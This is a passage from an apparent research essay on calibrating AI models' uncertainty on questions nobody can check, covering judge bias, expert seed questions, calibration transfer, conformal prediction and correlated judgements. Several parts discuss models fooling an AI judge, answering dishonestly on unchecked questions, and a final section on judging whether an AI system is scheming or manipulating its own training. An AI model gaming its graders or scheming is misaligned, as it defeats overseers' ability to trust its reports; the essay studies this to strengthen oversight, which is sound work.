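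The same idea makes rewards for intervals less noisy. The organiser scores every interval against the judge's rating. When it also checks an answer, it scores the interval against the check, subtracts the score against the judge, and adds 20 times the difference. Suppose a model gives an interval of 60 to 70 for a paper that the judge rates 65 and a careful review would rate 80. The model's penalty is 10 points without a check and 10 + 20 × (210 − 10) = 4,010 with one. With one answer in 20 checked, the average penalty is 210, the same as the score against the careful review. The model therefore can't gain on average by fooling the judge, but the noise is low only if the judge's ratings are usually close to the results of the checks.

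An average correction can hide errors that cancel out. A judge that adds six points to long answers and takes six from short ones has no average bias, but it misgrades every answer. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes finding such patterns with a regression that predicts each grade from who graded the answer, which model wrote it, and features such as length. Adding a term for each combination of grader and model shows whether an AI grader favours its own output. In a simulated example, a researcher and an AI grader both grade the same 100 answers, and the regression estimates how much lower the AI's grades are and how uncertain that estimate is. Once a developer knows that length matters, it can correct long and short answers separately, though each group then needs enough checks of its own.

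### Checks that are wrong, late or impossible

Expensive checks can be wrong too. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of a successful replication and found success rates from 29% to 75%. An organiser should therefore ask for something more specific, such as the correlation that a particular replication will find. A replication with 100 participants still has a sampling error of about 0.1, so even if the model knows the true correlation exactly, its 90% interval must extend about 0.16 either side of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that unbiased noise in a check doesn't change the best report under a squared-error penalty. This is true when the model reports an average, but not when it reports an interval. Biased checks cause the same problem as biased human ratings.

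Checks can also arrive too late. The replication project was part of a larger programme that began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). A model from 2019 would have been retired long before then. The results are still useful for training a newer model that hasn't seen them, because a replication's outcome doesn't depend on who forecast it. A late review of a model's own research plan is less useful, because the current model might never write that plan.

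Reusing old checks of a judge is particularly risky during training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using the same checked sample for different models. In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose a new model learns to write flawed plans that the judge accepts 50% of the time instead of 30%. The judge now accepts 700 plans, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimate that 67% of the plans are sound, when only half are. The developer would see a 17-point improvement that came entirely from the judge accepting more flawed plans. To prevent this, the developer has to keep checking a few answers from each new version.

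Some questions have no chance of being checked, so weighting can't help. Forecasts about a policy become uncheckable if the government rejects it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes fixing this by choosing the action partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tried. A government could follow the forecasts 95% of the time and take the other option 5% of the time, multiplying the score by 20 in those cases. But it would sometimes have to choose a policy it expected to be worse, which few governments would accept for a national tax.

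Questions about catastrophes are even harder. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt. An adviser who can be paid only if the firm survives should answer zero, whatever the real risk. A model has the same incentive when asked about a disaster that would end the scoring. If a model can recognise questions that nobody will ever check, even a perfect audit of its other answers gives it no direct incentive to answer those questions honestly.

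## Carrying calibration over from questions with known answers

If training on questions with known answers has taught a model to judge its own uncertainty, it may also report that uncertainty honestly on questions whose answers nobody can check.

This hope depends on errors arising in the same way on both kinds of question. A model has to judge its uncertainty from clues, such as missing information or conflicting lines of reasoning. Training on checkable questions teaches it how often it is wrong when a given clue is present, which helps on uncheckable questions only if the clue goes with the same error rate there. Suppose that when all of a model's arguments agree, its estimates on checkable questions are off by more than 10 points one time in ten. Its arguments about a research plan might agree only because they all come from the same mistaken textbook, and its estimates could then be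 off by that much half the time.

### Seed questions for human experts

Analysts who consult human experts also face this problem. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a method called the classical model, which Roger Cooke and others developed in the 1980s. Experts answer the questions of interest and some "seed" questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analysts do or soon will. The analysts use each expert's answers to the seed questions to decide how much weight to give that expert on the questions of interest.

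In one study, researchers wanted to estimate the damage ship-borne invasive species had done in the Great Lakes. This required estimating what fishing and other benefits would have been worth if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened, which nobody can observe. Nine experts answered 41 questions of interest and 13 seed questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially. Government agencies later published the answers to the seed questions.

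For each question, the experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing these shares with the actual ones:

T = 2N × (sum over the four bins of s × ln(s / p))

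Here N is the number of seed questions, p is the share that a bin should contain and s is the share it actually contains. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, so higher is better. If the true values for ten questions fall in the four bins 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, the statistical accuracy is 0.68. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so that the 90% intervals miss six of the ten values, it is about 0.002.

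Experts also get an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and information scores, except that experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight. Information scores usually vary by a factor of about three within a panel, while accuracy scores vary by factors of thousands or more, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow intervals. The analysts then use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

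In the Great Lakes study, the nine experts' accuracy scores ranged from about two billionths to 0.45. Two experts received all the weight, 65% and 35%. Their combined forecast had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine experts counted equally. The equally weighted forecast's 90% intervals were also 34% wider on average. The researchers estimated the damage at about $138 million a year.

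Experts often differ widely in accuracy. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 that involved about 320 established experts, only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

The 0.93 overstates how well the method performs, because the researchers set the weights using the same 13 answers. A fair test needs the true values for the questions of interest, which are rarely available. Colson and Cooke report that analysts later obtained them for only two of 45 older studies and for none of the 33 newer ones.

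Researchers have therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports this test for 49 studies, with 80% of the seed questions used to set the weights. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the studies. Their average accuracy score was slightly lower (0.43 compared with 0.54), but their forecasts were considerably more informative.

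Critics have disputed this advantage. Clemen (2008), in *Comments*, asked whether the method encourages experts to be honest about each question. Its supporters claim only that honesty is the best policy over a large number of questions. Clemen also asked how the method performs on new questions, left out one seed question at a time to test this, and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. According to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

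Cooke objects that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives tails a 50% chance. If we leave out one tails result, the remaining results favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted forecast gives the tails result we left out only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse when we leave out a heads result, so every test makes the weights look worse than they are.

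Bolger and Rowe (2014), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued more broadly that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to help much, because it is hard to construct a valid measure of expertise. A 2015 reply with the same title pointed out that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance.

Those data do show that experts differ in skill. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi shuffled the experts' answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts also differed only by chance, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They acknowledge that if something specific to the seed questions caused the differences, the results might not extend to the questions of interest. There is therefore good evidence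 that skill carries over from one seed question to another, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to questions nobody can check.

Seed questions can also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. If several depend on the same oil price, one surprise can make a perfectly calibrated expert miss them all. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Under his model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones. Similarly, an AI model's thousand forecasts about one month's news can all be affected by the same surprises, so they may be weak evidence of how the model would do in another month.

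Colson and Cooke warn against using almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, as seed questions. Experts do no better on these than other people, and their results don't predict how well they do on the questions of interest in their field. This is evidence against calibrating AI models on trivia, although a model's errors on different subjects may be related in ways that a person's are not.

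### Transfer between tasks in language models

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had an early success in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, to write paragraphs containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". First, the model wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and another model summarised them, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. Llama learned to imitate these summaries. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a separate model read each paragraph Llama wrote and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

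Although all the training questions were trivia, the model was also better calibrated on science and biomedical questions than versions trained only to be factual. The improvement extended to biographies of 500 people, which it had not been trained to write. But Band and colleagues removed subjective claims from the biographies before scoring them, so the test covers claims such as dates and job titles, but not judgments such as whether someone's work was important.

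In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question from a model and calculated their entropy, which is high when the answers differ in meaning. They used questions with known answers to convert each entropy into a probability of error. They then trained the model to state that probability directly, so that users wouldn't need to sample several answers. The table shows the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model on trivia-style questions like those in training and on school mathematics problems, which were new to it.

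| Training | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 32.2% |
| None, but the model reasons first | 34.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward for squared error | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Reward for matching the entropy-based probability | 7.2% | 3.2% |

Both rewards improved calibration on trivia, but only the entropy-based one did so on mathematics. Better calibration on familiar questions therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration on unfamiliar ones. The 3.2% calibration error also looks better than it is, because a model can get a low error by stating roughly its average accuracy every time. Given one right and one wrong mathematics answer, the model assigned lower confidence to the wrong one only 67% of the time, compared with 82% for trivia.

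The method of Jenane and colleagues is appealing for uncheckable questions because entropy can be calculated without knowing the answer. But the conversion from entropy to error comes from questions with one right answer. If a model writes ten different research plans, all ten may be good, and the high entropy would wrongly indicate uncertainty.

Other experiments found transfer between checkable tasks. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on questions about obscure facts, even though it rarely answered them correctly. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), training on school mathematics reduced calibration error on science questions by 71% for one small model and 33% for another. RLCR, the calibration reward described earlier, also helped on unfamiliar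 questions, but the error there remained much larger than on familiar ones.

Transfer can also make confidence estimates worse. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) fitted corrections to models' confidence on one set of questions and applied them to another. The table shows the average squared error of the corrected confidence on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

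| Questions used to fit the correction | Basic correction | Correction based on the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.128 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.240 |

On exam questions, the basic correction fitted on PopQA made the confidence far worse than no correction. PopQA asks about obscure facts, which the model usually gets wrong, so the correction probably lowered its confidence too much on exam questions, which it usually gets right. Corrections based on signs of trouble in the model's written reasoning transferred much better, presumably because a faulty argument is a similar sign of error in any subject.

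Subject matter does not reliably predict which transfers will work. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a method for adjusting how models word their confidence reduced one measure of error on MMLU by 0.36 when trained on a reading-comprehension set, but by only 0.11 when trained on MMLU itself. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) used science questions to find a pattern in models' internal activations that helped them choose correct answers. Using the pattern raised accuracy on biology questions by about 20 percentage points but lowered it by 11 to 27 points on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings.

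All of these experiments used tasks with correct answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes subjective advice and creative writing, and warns that calibration may transfer poorly even to specialised factual subjects. Successful transfer from trivia to mathematics is some evidence that models learn a general skill, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a mistake that their teachers also make.

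Researchers could come closer by testing models on tasks that specialists can judge reliably but other people can't, and on research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. A developer could train a model using only non-specialists' judgements and checkable questions, then see whether its 90% intervals contain the specialists' answers 90% of the time. Poor coverage would be a strong warning. Even good coverage, though encouraging, wouldn't show whether the intervals are reliable on questions that specialists themselves get wrong.

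### Why conformal guarantees lapse

Conformal prediction has a proven coverage guarantee, but the guarantee holds only when the new questions are similar to the checked ones.

Suppose a model's errors on 1,000 checked questions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points. Conformal adjustment then gives 90% intervals that extend about 10 points either side of each estimate. If the errors on uncheckable questions have a standard deviation of 12, the same intervals contain only 59% of the true values. If the standard deviation is still 6 but the estimates are 10 points too high on average, they contain 49%. Checking a million questions instead of a thousand would not fix either problem, because it would only give a more precise measurement of the errors on checkable questions.

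An organiser can correct for some differences between the checked questions and the new ones. If the new questions include more theoretical papers, the organiser can give more weight to the model's errors on the checked theoretical papers. This works only if some theoretical papers have been checked and the model makes the same kinds of error on the new ones. The method can't be used for research plans if nobody has ever checked one.

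Uncheckable questions are also likely to differ from checkable ones in ways that affect calibration. People tend to have answers where they have good measurements, which also help them find and correct shared mistakes. The checked questions would then come from the areas where a model's training data are most reliable. Even for the same kind of question, coverage can fall sharply when conditions change, as it did for COVID-19 case forecasts when waves were growing.

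### Checks that need no answers

Contradictions between a model's answers reveal some errors even without any true values. If a model's 50% interval for a paper's rating is 61 to 69, its 90% interval must contain that range. If its central 90% interval is 55 to 75, its estimate of the chance of a rating above 75 should be 5%.

A change of units shouldn't change the belief either. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, an interval of 55 to 75 should become 5.5 to 7.5. If the question is how many points the paper will fall short of 100, the answer should be 25 to 45.

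Forecasts of parts must also fit the forecast of the whole. If a model's mean forecast is 50 citations for each of four papers, its mean forecast for their total must be 200. The width of the interval for the total depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose the forecasts are normally distributed and the 90% interval for each paper is 30 to 70. The interval for the total should then be 160 to 240 if the four errors are independent, and 120 to 280 if they are perfectly correlated. An interval wider than 120 to 280 contradicts the forecasts for the separate papers. One narrower than 160 to 240 is consistent with them only if the model's forecasts assume that overestimates for some papers tend to accompany underestimates for others.

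When a model fails one of these checks, at least one of its answers is wrong, whatever the truth is. For example, GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed when Epstein and colleagues asked for 99% intervals instead of 90% ones, so its intervals had probably hardly widened. Comparing the widths of the two sets would have exposed the problem without any known answers.

Passing the checks proves much less, because they test only whether the answers could all come from one probability distribution, and that distribution can be wrong. Suppose a model bases its intervals on a standard deviation of 2 points for the errors in its ratings, when the true figure is 12. Its 50% interval extends about 1.3 points either side of its estimate, and its 90% interval about 3.3 points. The wider interval contains the narrower one, both convert correctly to any scale, and the forecasts for parts are consistent with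 the forecast for the whole, yet the 90% intervals contain only 22% of the true values.

Consistency is even less useful as the only reward in training. A model that rates every paper exactly 65, with a zero-width interval at every level, passes all of these checks, so they are better for rejecting bad forecasts than for confirming good ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, notes that calibration differs from its other examples because it requires an external source of truth.

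### Combining a hundred judgements

Even if calibration carries over perfectly to every judgement, a conclusion drawn from many of them can be badly overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider AI systems that do safety research on their successors. Someone must eventually combine that research into one probability that the next system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

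They imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

Suppose an honest system always passes each paper's test, a scheming one passes half the time, and the initial chance of scheming is 50%. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce that chance to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming system passes every test, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming only to about 17%.

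Averages have the same problem because, as with ensembles of forecasts, adding more judgements can't remove the errors they share. Suppose 100 judgements of the same quantity each have an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the error of their average, and what happens if someone assumes the errors are independent and gives a 90% interval of 1.6 points either side of the average.

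| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average's error | Number of independent judgements worth as much | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 17 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2 | 18% |

A correlation of 0.2 could have several sources. Bowkis and colleagues point to AI systems doing the research that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and papers that share methods. They add that the correlations can change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once. Relying on a few key papers would make the correlations simpler, but someone would have to trust the AI's choice of papers.

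The best reply is that models can learn to handle correlated evidence on checkable questions. A developer could ask for an interval around the total of 100 related quantities, such as hospital admissions in 100 cities, and score it once the numbers are known. A model that treated the cities as independent would give far too narrow an interval and score poorly. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose testing AI systems on sets of correlated events. Developers can also reduce the correlation by using different models and methods. In the table, lowering the correlation from 0.2 to 0.05 nearly halves the error, which no number of extra judgements could do.

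This reply shows that overconfidence isn't inevitable. If each judgement is calibrated, we can even estimate the correlation without any answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the 100 judgements differ from each other with a standard deviation of about 8.9 points instead of 10, and

correlation = 1 − (8.9 / 10)² ≈ 0.2

We would need many sets of judgements to measure such a small difference. More importantly, the 10 in this formula is the judges' own estimate of their error, which has been tested only on checkable questions. If their true error on uncheckable questions is 20, and the judgements still differ by 8.9, then the correlation is 0.8, but the formula would still give 0.2 because we would be using 10. The average would typically be off by about 18 points.
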